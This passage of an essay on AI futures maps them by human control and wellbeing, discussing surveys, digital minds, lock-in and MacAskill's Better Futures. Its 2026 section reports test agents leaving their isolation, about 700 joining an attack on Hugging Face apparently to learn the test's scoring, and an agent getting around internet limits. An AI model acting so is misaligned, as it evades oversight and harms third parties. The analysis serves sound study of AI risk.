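Lo and Zhao call the moment when this control ends "decoupling". Afterwards, the AI population moves towards whatever share of helpful copies selection favours, regardless of what people achieved before. If people still rescue or reward helpful AI more than selfish AI, and AI still benefits enough from it, some helpfulness can last. If selection no longer favours any helpfulness, the least helpful type that exists takes over.

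The change could be quick by historical standards. Suppose helping takes 5% of resources, people treat all AI alike, shocks are rare, and there are 50 training cycles in a human generation. Each generation, the ratio of fully helpful to fully selfish copies then falls to about 0.95⁵⁰, or 8%, of its previous value. If helpful copies outnumbered selfish ones by 99 to 1 at decoupling, the ratio would be about 8 to 1 a generation later, and selfish copies would be in the majority after two. People who wanted to prevent this would need to set the right rewards before giving up control, because every cycle of delay leaves fewer helpful copies to build on.

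Some of the model's pessimism comes from its assumptions. It defines selfish AI as harmful to people. If selfish AI merely ignored them, the human population would survive even if AI never helped. The model also treats people as a population that grows or shrinks, and AI behaviour as something that spreads by selection. It leaves out governments that could change the rules and AI systems that plan ahead. Lo and Zhao say nobody can yet reliably estimate the quantities in the model, and they present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

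Like Growiec and Prettner's model, this one doesn't count control as something people value, so "coexistence" could describe a world that people govern or one in which AI keeps them alive and makes all the decisions. Its narrower contribution to the control question is to support Kulveit and colleagues' fear that people will be less safe once AI no longer needs them, and to add that being needed protects people only if they can tell which systems deserve their help.

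### Losses of control in 2026

The arguments so far concern systems more capable or more independent than any that existed when the arguments were made. Events in 2026 gave some evidence about weaker versions of the same problems.

In July, OpenAI was testing the abilities of about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) concluded that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the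 company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, an agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-use training of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), instead linked the pause to earlier incidents.

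#### What a contained failure can show

The July attack is good evidence for some of the premises above. Isolation failed, hundreds of agents took part in something nobody had asked for, and their developer was slow to find out. The agents were not superintelligent, so oversight can break down well before AI outthinks people in general. The attack also suggests that developers can't simply rely on the permissions they think they have set.

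The July incident provides much less evidence about a permanent loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path to catastrophe into four steps, each of which needs its own evidence: something goes wrong, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, and people lose any realistic way to recover. In July, something went wrong and the effects began to spread, but people intervened and kept the ability to stop the systems involved. Stix and colleagues proposed a scale of severity and persistence, on which the incident would rank low for persistence.

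A run of successful recoveries would be weak evidence that people can always regain control. If every serious incident had a one in four chance of becoming permanent, ten recoveries in a row would still happen about 6% of the time, so ten would be too few to rule out a risk that large. The calculation also assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones, which may not be true as AI systems become more capable. In addition, people can only report failures that left them able to investigate, so the record could omit the worst ones.

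The pauses bear on Jedlička's dispute with Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička said that models of gradual decline leave out the feedback that slows the decline, and here OpenAI slowed down after a scare, even though this put it at some disadvantage. But OpenAI chose when to stop, and its largest run resumed within weeks. A pause of that length shows that a developer can briefly step back from a race, but not that it could stay out while its competitors continued.

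#### What voluntary delegation can show

People can also hand work over to AI without anything having failed. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic had already said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

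These numbers come from one company, whose own models made the ratings behind the 26% figure. People also supervised the work. An AI that leads a research project decides how to carry it out, which Chin and colleagues call operational control, but people can still choose which projects to fund and when to stop them. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months can't continue at that rate for long, because the share can't exceed 100% and the remaining work may be harder to delegate.

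The figures weaken the general argument that AI will be adopted slowly. The factories in Narayanan and Kapoor's example took decades to reorganise around electricity, but an AI company reorganised much of its own work around AI in months. Aguirre's warning about delegation under competitive pressure matters most here, because that work is the development of the next, more capable systems.

Delegation alone isn't permanent disempowerment, as Sienicki and Sienicki also say. It becomes permanent disempowerment only if people lose both their influence and any realistic way to regain it. Whether they could regain it depends on things the percentage doesn't measure, such as whether staff still understand the work, whether other tools could replace the AI, and whether someone has the authority to take a project back. If fewer people learn to do research because they expect AI to do it, as Kulveit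 and colleagues predict for jobs in general, people could lose the ability to take the work back while keeping the official right to do so. A company could test how well its staff can still do the work by giving some of the delegated projects back to human teams for a few months.

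## What experts and the public say

Pollsters and researchers have asked many thousands of people how they expect AI to turn out and what they would like to happen. The answers can't settle whether people will lose control. The best-known surveys also can't show whether those who expect to lose control expect to live badly, because their questions cover control and wellbeing one at a time or combine both in a single answer.

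### Extinction and disempowerment in one answer

Since 2016, Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports its fourth survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the team invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of five conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

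The survey's most quoted question is how likely future AI progress is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the 2023 round. The median answer rose from 5% in the 2023 round to 10% in the 2024 round, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%.

Opinion changed less than the doubled median suggests. People tend to give round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median a long way. If 52 of 100 researchers answer 5% and the other 48 answer 10%, the median is 5%. If three of them then switch to 10%, the median doubles. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose by only about two percentage points between the real surveys. One version of the question already had a median of 10% in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

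Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the way the question is framed. AI Impacts points out that everyone who completed the survey answered two of four versions of a question about outcomes similar to extinction, and that all four versions got similar answers. The result therefore probably doesn't depend on the wording of one version, but this doesn't show what respondents thought "disempowerment" meant.

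Portfolio interprets the question as covering only a loss of power about as catastrophic as extinction. Protector God might not count under that interpretation, because its inhabitants live well. Someone else could reasonably count it, because the inhabitants have lost control for good. A researcher who gives extinction a 4% chance and a future like Protector God 16% could therefore answer either 4% or 20%. Nobody could tell from her answer which interpretation she had chosen, so nobody could place it on a two-axis map.

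The 2023 round also addressed the wellbeing axis by asking how good or bad "high-level machine intelligence" would be for humans. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Of the researchers surveyed, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's a Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes the researchers who ran the survey, who described this as somewhat lower than the 41 to 51% who gave extinction or severe disempowerment more than a 10% chance. Some respondents may have expected a loss of control that wasn't extremely bad, but the questions also differed in other ways, so the gap is only weak evidence of this.

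#### Who answers, and what else worries them

The 2024 survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list of researchers. Some people who have worked at these companies are more worried than the median respondent. Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed current and former employees, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports two of their estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they aren't representative.

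People who seek out the subject can give very different answers from researchers in general. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a version of the AI Impacts question was 50.5%. The organisers had changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank space, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also names self-selection as a likely reason for the difference. Selection can also work in the other direction, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

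Wording has a large effect even on forecasts of when something will happen. In the 2024 round, the researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. When asked when machines could automate every occupation, they gave a date 56 years later, 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know why the two dates are so far apart. Because the researchers' answers about timing differ by half a century, a difference of a few percentage points on a question about disempowerment shouldn't carry much weight.

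The 2024 respondents were also more worried about what people might do with AI than about AI taking over. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread was a substantial or extreme concern. Around 70% said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 46% said it of a powerful AI with badly set goals. These figures don't measure how likely respondents thought each outcome was, and people can worry more about a likely nuisance than an unlikely disaster. But a control axis that measures only whether humans or machines are in charge would leave out the risk from authoritarian rulers, which concerned more of these researchers than an AI with badly set goals did.

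### Extinction on its own

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. AI experts gave it a 3% chance.

Both figures are compatible with a much higher answer to the AI Impacts question, because neither includes futures in which people survive without control. A superforecaster could expect AI to be running the world by 2100 and still answer 0.38%. The tournament's question covers only futures without people, which belong in the margin of a two-axis map.

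### How a catastrophe would happen

In a 2021 survey, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked leading researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how it had happened. The respondents divided the probability among several scenarios, including three of the takeover stories described earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* introduced the results to a wider audience.

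| Cause of the catastrophe | Average share |
|---|---|
| A single superintelligence, as in "brain in a box" | 16% |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | 18% |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | 16% |
| War and misuse | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. They don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. A researcher who agreed with the averages and put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% would assign 2.6% to war and misuse, or 0.26% if they put the overall chance at 1%.

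Respondents gave about half the probability to the three takeover scenarios, and some who chose "other" described variations on them, so the true share for takeover was above half. The list may have encouraged this by naming three ways for a takeover to happen. Respondents gave another quarter to disasters in which AI doesn't take power. These experts had thought about AI risk more than almost anyone, and many of the catastrophes they imagined would be at the bottom of the map, where wellbeing is low, but not necessarily on the left, where humans have little control.

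### Control over everyday decisions

One expert survey asked about control without mentioning catastrophe. Between 28 June and 22 August 2022, Elon University and the Pew Research Center asked technology developers, business leaders, researchers and activists whether, by 2035, designers would build AI-powered systems that let people "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" relevant to their lives. Elon University's *Anonymous Responses* (2023) reports that 56% answered no and 44% yes.

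Elon University's *Imagining the Internet Center/Pew Research report* describes its sample of 540 respondents as nonscientific, so the 56% doesn't represent experts as a whole. They also answered before ChatGPT was released. The question concerns control over personal choices, such as which treatment to accept or how to invest for retirement. Someone could expect people to lose this kind of control to a badly designed app while voters kept full control over the direction of society. Losing *easy* control is also a much smaller loss than losing control altogether.

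The written comments show that a yes or no answer is a poor guide to views on wellbeing. Marcus Foth said it would be good if the people now in control were no longer making the decisions in 2035. Paul Saffo feared that whoever manages the machines would grant people "just enough agency to keep you from noticing your captivity". Both men expected or imagined a loss of control, but Foth would put it near the top of the map and Saffo probably near the bottom.

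An anonymous respondent thought people would keep control if they wanted it, but might stop caring about it. The respondent compared this to a hospital visit, where patients make the final decision but choose from options they can't easily judge. If AI advice becomes good enough, people may follow it every time, and their right to refuse will matter much less. This future counts as a yes in the survey, although machines would make most of the decisions in practice.

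Many of those who answered no said that governments and companies had little reason to give users control. They predicted that people would lose control to other people, which is closer to 1984 than to Conquerors.

### Two questions in the same survey

A few surveys have covered both human control and how people will fare, but in separate questions. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to become too advanced for humans to control, and how likely it was to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 63% thought the loss of control was somewhat or very likely, and 53% thought the destruction of humanity was.

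These two numbers don't determine how many people gave both answers. If everyone who expected destruction also expected a loss of control, 53% of the sample expected both. At least 16% must have expected both, because 63% and 53% add up to 116%. The share of Americans who thought people would probably lose control but probably wouldn't be destroyed could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 47%. YouGov could find the true figure by comparing each person's two answers.

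A small survey of experts shows the same gap. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 48.5% expected AI to have a fairly or very good effect on humanity in the long run, while 29.1% expected a bad one. It also reports that 63.7% found it at least somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years, so at least 12% held both views. These views can be consistent, because a person can expect a good outcome and still see a serious chance of a terrible one.

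The public seems more pessimistic than experts about wellbeing. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Neither group had to say whether people would still be in control.

In a September 2026 poll for Politico, Public First asked more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries about the risk of AI destroying humanity. In each country, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). The result shows that the worry is common in all six countries, but it can't be compared with the researchers' percentages because one person might use "moderate" for a 5% chance and another for 40%.

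### What the public wants

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten American adults think the government should make it a priority to protect American workers and keep AI under human control. The poll comes from AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. However, it is easy to agree that something should be a priority when the question doesn't mention what people might have to give up.

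Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) comes closer to asking whether people would make a sacrifice. The institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, after giving them short definitions of the technologies. Of these, 64% thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted developers to build it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for restrictions on such systems, which is a reason to check the survey's wording carefully.

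The answer "safe and controllable" combines the two axes, so a respondent who cared only about safety and one who cared only about control would both choose it. The AI in Protector God may be safe even though nobody can control it, and a tyrant's obedient AI is controllable but unsafe for the tyrant's subjects. The 64% also includes people who want a permanent ban and people who would be satisfied by good test results, and these two groups would support very different laws.

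Other polls give different figures for similar questions. In each country in the Politico poll, 45% to 51% thought that AI was already advanced enough and that development should pause, while 31% to 40% wanted it to continue for the benefits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a 16–18 September poll of 2,051 American adults, found that most people worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026. The share who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%, and the wording of the question differed in each poll.

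AI researchers are more divided about speed. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked them which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. A faster pace was chosen by 34%, the current pace by 29% and a slower pace by 34%. In the Cybernews survey, nearly 40% of researchers wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, but that survey was much smaller and took place almost two years later, so the two results don't show a trend.

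All these questions about speed concern what to do now. A person could want to slow down because she fears losing control, fears losing her job, or thinks good regulation takes time, so her answer doesn't show where her preferred future falls on either axis.

Some surveys ask people to weigh AI's benefits against its risks. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that most of the national security professionals it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026) reports that in several countries in the Politico poll, many people would let their own country fall behind if that made development safer and more responsible. Both results are about national advantage, so they don't show how much health or comfort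 people would give up to keep control.

### Choosing between whole futures

In 2017, alongside *Life 3.0*, the Future of Life Institute ran a survey asking who should be in control and which of Tegmark's twelve scenarios people would prefer. No other survey comes as close to covering both axes at once. The institute published the first 14,866 answers. Anyone could take part, and many participants probably found the survey through the book or the institute, so the results don't represent the public.

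Choosing a scenario means choosing a position on both axes, but the choice doesn't show why someone made it. Someone who picks Egalitarian Utopia might want humans to govern themselves, or might just like the guaranteed income. A first choice also doesn't show how someone would rank the other eleven scenarios. Two people who both choose Egalitarian Utopia might disagree about whether Protector God is better than 1984.

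The Forecasting Research Institute has also shown experts whole scenarios, in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, but it asked which one reality would resemble, not which one they wanted. The scenarios differed in how quickly AI would progress by 2030. Experts predicted how many of their fellow panellists would later choose each scenario as the best match, and on average they expected 23% to choose the "rapid" one. Although the scenarios were long, the question was hard to follow, and the institute first reported the 23% as if it were the probability of rapid progress. An update to *Introducing LEAP* explains that the institute corrected this after a reader criticised it.

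### A question that keeps the axes separate

A survey could ask about control and wellbeing jointly with a question like this:

*Suppose that by 2100 AI systems can do almost every intellectual task better than people. Divide 100 points among the outcomes below, giving more points to the ones you think are more likely.*

| | Most people live at least as well as people do today | Most people live worse than people do today |
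|---|---|---|
| People can still choose society's main goals and reverse major decisions, including decisions by AI | A | B |
| People can no longer do this | C | D |

*E: There are no people left.*

Extinction is a separate option, outside both axes. The wellbeing axis uses today as its boundary, which most respondents can picture. Respondents who give points to A or B should also say whether most adults would share this control or only a small group would have it. Otherwise, a state like the one in Orwell's *1984* could end up in the same cell as a democracy.

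The answers would show how closely each respondent connects control with wellbeing. If someone gives 60 points to A, 20 to B, 5 to C, 10 to D and 5 to E, she thinks people have a 75% chance of living well if they keep control (60 out of 80), but only a 25% chance if they lose it or die out (5 out of 20). Another respondent might give C 15 points and D none, and leave the rest unchanged. He sees the same 20% chance that people lose control or die out, but thinks they would have a 75% chance of living well in that case (15 out of 20). Both respondents could give the same answer to the AI Impacts question.

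Three of the five options have no human control, so respondents who lean towards giving each option equal weight would start near 60% for losing control. To measure this effect, the survey could instead ask half the sample a series of questions. These respondents would estimate the chance that people die out, the chance that people lose control if they survive, and the chance of living well with control and without it. Multiplying these estimates gives a figure for each of the five outcomes. If the two halves of the sample gave very different figures, the format would be influencing the answers.

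A survey of preferences could use the same four cells without the points. Nearly everyone would rank A first, so the more useful comparison is between B, where people govern themselves and live worse than today, and C, where they live well under an AI they can't overrule. For respondents who choose B, interviewers could then improve life in C, for example by adding ten healthy years to everyone's life at each step, until they switched to C. The switching point would show how much they would give up to keep control, as the quiz experiments did with $20 bets, although the survey choice would be hypothetical.

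## What the two axes leave out

Even a survey that separated control from wellbeing would group some very different futures together. People in two worlds can have equal control and equally good lives even though animals and machines fare much better in one world than in the other. The worlds may also differ in whether they can change course and in how far they fall short of what they could have been.

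### Beings other than humans

Suppose an elected government confines the AI in Enslaved God and shares the wealth fairly. The AI might feel nothing, or it might be conscious and suffer in each of its trillion copies. People govern themselves and live well in both cases, so both go in the top right corner of the map.

A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The experts' median estimate was a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle. They gave a 73% chance that somebody will create one, roughly even odds that it will happen before 2050, and a 4.5% chance that it would happen before 2026. Although that last date has passed, nobody can check the forecast because there is no agreed test for machine consciousness.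 People who study digital minds probably take the possibility more seriously than most.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that digital minds could matter a great deal if they exist. In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin summarise two of their reasons. Software can reproduce so quickly that digital minds might soon far outnumber people, and electronic circuits are much faster than nerve cells. A mind that ran 700,000 times as fast as a human brain would live through 80 years in about an hour.

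On the scale from −10 to 10 used earlier for wellbeing, eight billion people at 8 have a total of 64 billion. Adding a trillion digital minds at −1, slightly worse than not existing, would bring the total down to −936 billion. If there were a 5% chance that the digital minds felt anything, the expected total would be 14 billion, and at 10% it would be −36 billion. With these invented numbers, someone could be 90% sure that the digital minds felt nothing and still think Enslaved God was worse than a world with no one in it.

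Sceptics doubt that software can have experiences at all, however intelligently it behaves. A system trained on human writing will describe feelings whether or not it has any, so those descriptions are weak evidence. Dorsch and colleagues would avoid the question of machine consciousness and base a being's claim to care on precarity, its need to keep exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings to rebuild its unstable parts. Present-day software doesn't do this. Animals do, but so do bacteria, so precarity alone can't settle how much care something deserves.

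Wrongly treating machines as conscious could also do harm. *Better Futures*, a series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) for the research organisation Forethought, considers mistakes in both directions. If people own digital minds as they own other software, the minds might have much worse lives than they could have had, and owning them might be wrong even if they enjoyed their work. If digital minds get the vote, they could soon form a large majority and run society. That would move the dot to the left, and anyone who thinks human values are especially important might see it as a disaster.

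The same uncertainty affects judgements about AI takeovers. MacAskill points out that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who calls the takeover bad for the long run is therefore judging that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. The two paperclip futures in *60+ Possible Futures* differ only in whether the AI is conscious. They are equally bad for people, but one may be worse overall.

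Animals raise a similar problem, though there is less doubt that they can suffer. An Egalitarian Utopia that kept factory farms would have the same position on both axes as one that had closed them. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and that this may cancel most or all of humanity's gains in wellbeing. That conclusion depends on how much a hen's suffering counts against a person's happiness, and people disagree widely about that.

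A third axis for the wellbeing of other beings would need an answer to that question, and three axes are hard to read on a flat screen. Averaging all beings together would keep the chart flat, but a trillion programs would outweigh eight billion people, so a dot's height would barely reflect how humans fare. A simpler solution is to colour each dot by how other beings fare, with grey for "unknown", which would apply to most dots in futures with advanced AI.

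### Time and permanence

A dot shows a future at one moment, but societies keep changing. Two countries in 2060 could share a dot, with AI running the hospitals, the tax office and the power grid, voters still choosing the government, and people living better than they do today. In one country, every transfer of authority to AI expires after ten years unless parliament renews it, and engineers practise running the grid without AI. In the other, transfers renew automatically, and the last engineer who could run the grid without AI has retired.

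In 2060, both countries are at the same point on the two axes. If the AI systems then start to serve people badly, the first country can take back the decisions it delegated. The second country's parliament has the same legal right, but using it would cut off the electricity. People there delegated decisions, prospered and then lost the power to reverse the delegation, though no single event looked like a takeover.

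#### What lock-in means

Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less so afterwards. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows.

Under this definition, a locked-in world can keep changing. If either the United States or China became dominant after building superintelligence, its system of government might later change beyond recognition, but which country won could still affect how well things went for everyone afterwards. The definition also covers rulers who could give up power but never will. Testing only whether escape is possible would miss this case.

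Other definitions of lock-in are narrower. *What is Lock-In* quotes one that requires a property of the world to be very likely to hold for a very long time. *Here Are The Pathways* uses the term for a feature, "typically a negative element of human culture", that stays stable for centuries or longer. Describing the feature as typically negative makes it easy to overlook good futures that are just as permanent.

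#### How AI could make a regime last

Past regimes ended because rulers died, their successors wanted something else, rivals invaded or new inventions upset the balance of power. MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove many of these causes of change. His main example, which follows Finnveden and his co-authors, is a dominant government that wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely.

1. The government trains an AI to understand the constitution and to make enforcing it its goal.
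2. It gives the AI command of the police and armed forces, or builds police and military robots that obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AI in several places so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, a job the Supreme Court does now. The plan works only if the first AI has the intended goal, because the later steps would preserve any mistake in it.

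A government wouldn't need all this technology at the start. It might secure power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those to secure 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage is twice as long as the last and has a 90% chance of success, five stages last 310 years, and the chance of completing them all is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A government that could secure only 10 years at a time would need 31 successes to last as long, and its chance would be under 4%.

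MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variation in how good the future will be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI taking power. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a reader's critique, accepts that such events could have lasting effects but finds no evidence that anyone can predict whether the effects will be good. People who lived forever might entrench their mistakes or learn from them. The critique also adds banning new technology as a way to prevent change, which the rulers in 1984 and the AI in Gatekeeper both do.

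#### Are the bad futures the irreversible ones?

GLOBAÏA concludes from its map that "the downside scenarios are the ones that cannot be reversed". If so, the bad futures should be permanent and the good ones reversible. Seven of Tegmark's scenarios, sorted here using Conn's summaries, fit only part of this pattern.

| | People could probably undo it | People probably could not |
|---|---|---|
| People fare well | Egalitarian Utopia | Protector God, Benevolent Dictator |
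| People fare badly | 1984 | Zookeeper, Conquerors, Self-Destruction |

Most of the bad futures are permanent, but so are two of the three good ones. In this small sample, permanence depends less on how people fare than on whether any people can still overrule whoever is in charge. A kind AI might return power if people asked, but in Protector God many people doubt that the AI exists.

The position of 1984 is the least certain. Its ban on superintelligence is supposed to be permanent, but human regimes have always ended. MacAskill imagines what might have happened if Stalin could have copied his mind, or trained an AI to imitate it, and filled the army, police and Politburo with the copies. He also thinks a future dictator could design citizens who approved of the regime, which would make surveillance unnecessary. With that technology, 1984 would move to the right-hand column of the table.

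GLOBAÏA's pattern may also come partly from how people write scenarios. Authors who worry about the long run look for disasters that last, so they would treat a tyranny that collapsed after forty years as a stage on the way to another future.

Permanence can be good. Most people would be glad if the abolition of slavery could never be undone, and two countries might both benefit from a peace treaty that AI systems reliably enforced. The danger is that people may be stuck with a decision they later recognise as wrong. MacAskill's suggestions for keeping options open therefore include explicitly temporary commitments.

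To show time properly, a map would need an arrow for every future, and 26 arrows would cross and hide one another. Each arrow would also need dates, which most of the original stories don't give. Using hollow dots for futures that people could probably undo and solid dots for the rest would add only one symbol. Readers could then test GLOBAÏA's claim at a glance, though they would still have to trust the mapmaker's judgement of what people could undo.

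### How good the future could have been

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. This world belongs in the top right corner of a two-axis map, but so does the best world humanity could feasibly create. MacAskill thinks the gap between these two worlds might be far larger than the gap between common-sense utopia and the present.

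He divides improving the future into two parts. Surviving, S, is the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century, for example through extinction or permanent disempowerment. Flourishing, F, is the expected value of the future if we avoid such a loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is therefore S × F.

MacAskill's illustration, which is close to his own views, assumes an 80% chance of survival (S = 0.8) and surviving futures that average 10% of the best feasible value (F = 0.1). Removing all risk to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

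The general ratio is S(1 − F) / (F(1 − S)), which depends heavily on F. If F were 0.8 instead of 0.1, the two problems would be the same size. MacAskill's conclusion therefore depends on whether futures that seem excellent achieve so little of what is possible.

#### Why a good future might fall short

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a single mistake could waste most of the future's potential, even if nobody living in it noticed. A civilisation that stayed in one solar system might achieve a tiny part of what it could have achieved by spreading across a galaxy. People might also act on the wrong theory of wellbeing. The main theories mostly agree today, because money, health and education make people better off according to all of them. But a civilisation able to design new kinds of minds would have to choose between, say, machines in permanent bliss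 and beings with friendships and achievements.

Their simplest model treats the value of the future as a product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02 because one of them is so low. The expected product of N factors is 2⁻ᴺ, or about 0.03 for five factors. With five factors, a future at the 99.9th percentile would score about 0.48, and only about 1.5% of futures would score at least half that.

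The model multiplies its factors, so one low score can remove most of a future's value, but it doesn't show that real value works this way. If the factors were added, the same score would reduce the total only slightly. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication with the example of a person whose life is going well except for severe depression. One serious problem can ruin a life, but it doesn't follow that a happy civilisation loses most of its value by staying in one solar system.

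#### The main objections

Many readers will think common-sense utopia is nearly as good as things can get. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this an "easygoing" view and test it with a gamble. If common-sense utopia has only a tenth of the value of the best feasible future, then an 11% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Most people would find that absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious, and say that a person could hope such a gamble happens while thinking it wrong to take one on behalf of others.

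An easygoing view is most natural if value has an upper limit that a happy world can approach without settling the galaxy. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that these views have their own problems. If good and bad things count separately and only the good has a low limit, a small proportion of suffering is enough to remove most of the value of a very large future. If they count together and there is no limit to how bad things can get, a small chance of a terrible future can make extinction look preferable. These problems make easygoing views harder to accept, but accepting the alternative also means believing something very implausible.

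*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* objects that the product model leaves out futures worse than extinction, such as ones that spread suffering wildlife across the universe or mistreat digital minds. Including these futures changes the advice as well as the numbers, because multiplying a negative quality of life, such as −0.5, by a larger population makes the result worse. Helping humanity grow more powerful could therefore do harm. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they don't consider such futures unimportant or very unlikely.

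The critique also questions whether people today can deliberately improve the distant future. For example, a space treaty written now might prevent a better one that could be written later with help from superintelligent advisers. MacAskill considers the difficulty of making progress the strongest argument against his position, and claims only that work on Flourishing is about as important as work on Surviving.

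Another reader questioned the series' comparison of a near-best future to a small island that a ship is trying to reach. Since the ship will probably miss, he would rather improve it so that it reliably finds better waters. Moorhouse replied that aiming for great futures is meant as a rule of thumb, and that he hopes it mostly leads to the same actions as gradual improvement. He also warned that a low score doesn't mean an empty world, because the joy and freedom in common-sense utopia would be real even if a far better world were possible.

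Showing this dimension would take more than a colour or a hollow dot, because a mapmaker would have to choose a moral theory before placing anything. Someone with a different theory would have to redraw the whole chart. If the best feasible future were thousands of times better than common-sense utopia, almost every other future would also fall in a thin band at the bottom, and readers could no longer tell Protector God from 1984.

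### When an omission matters

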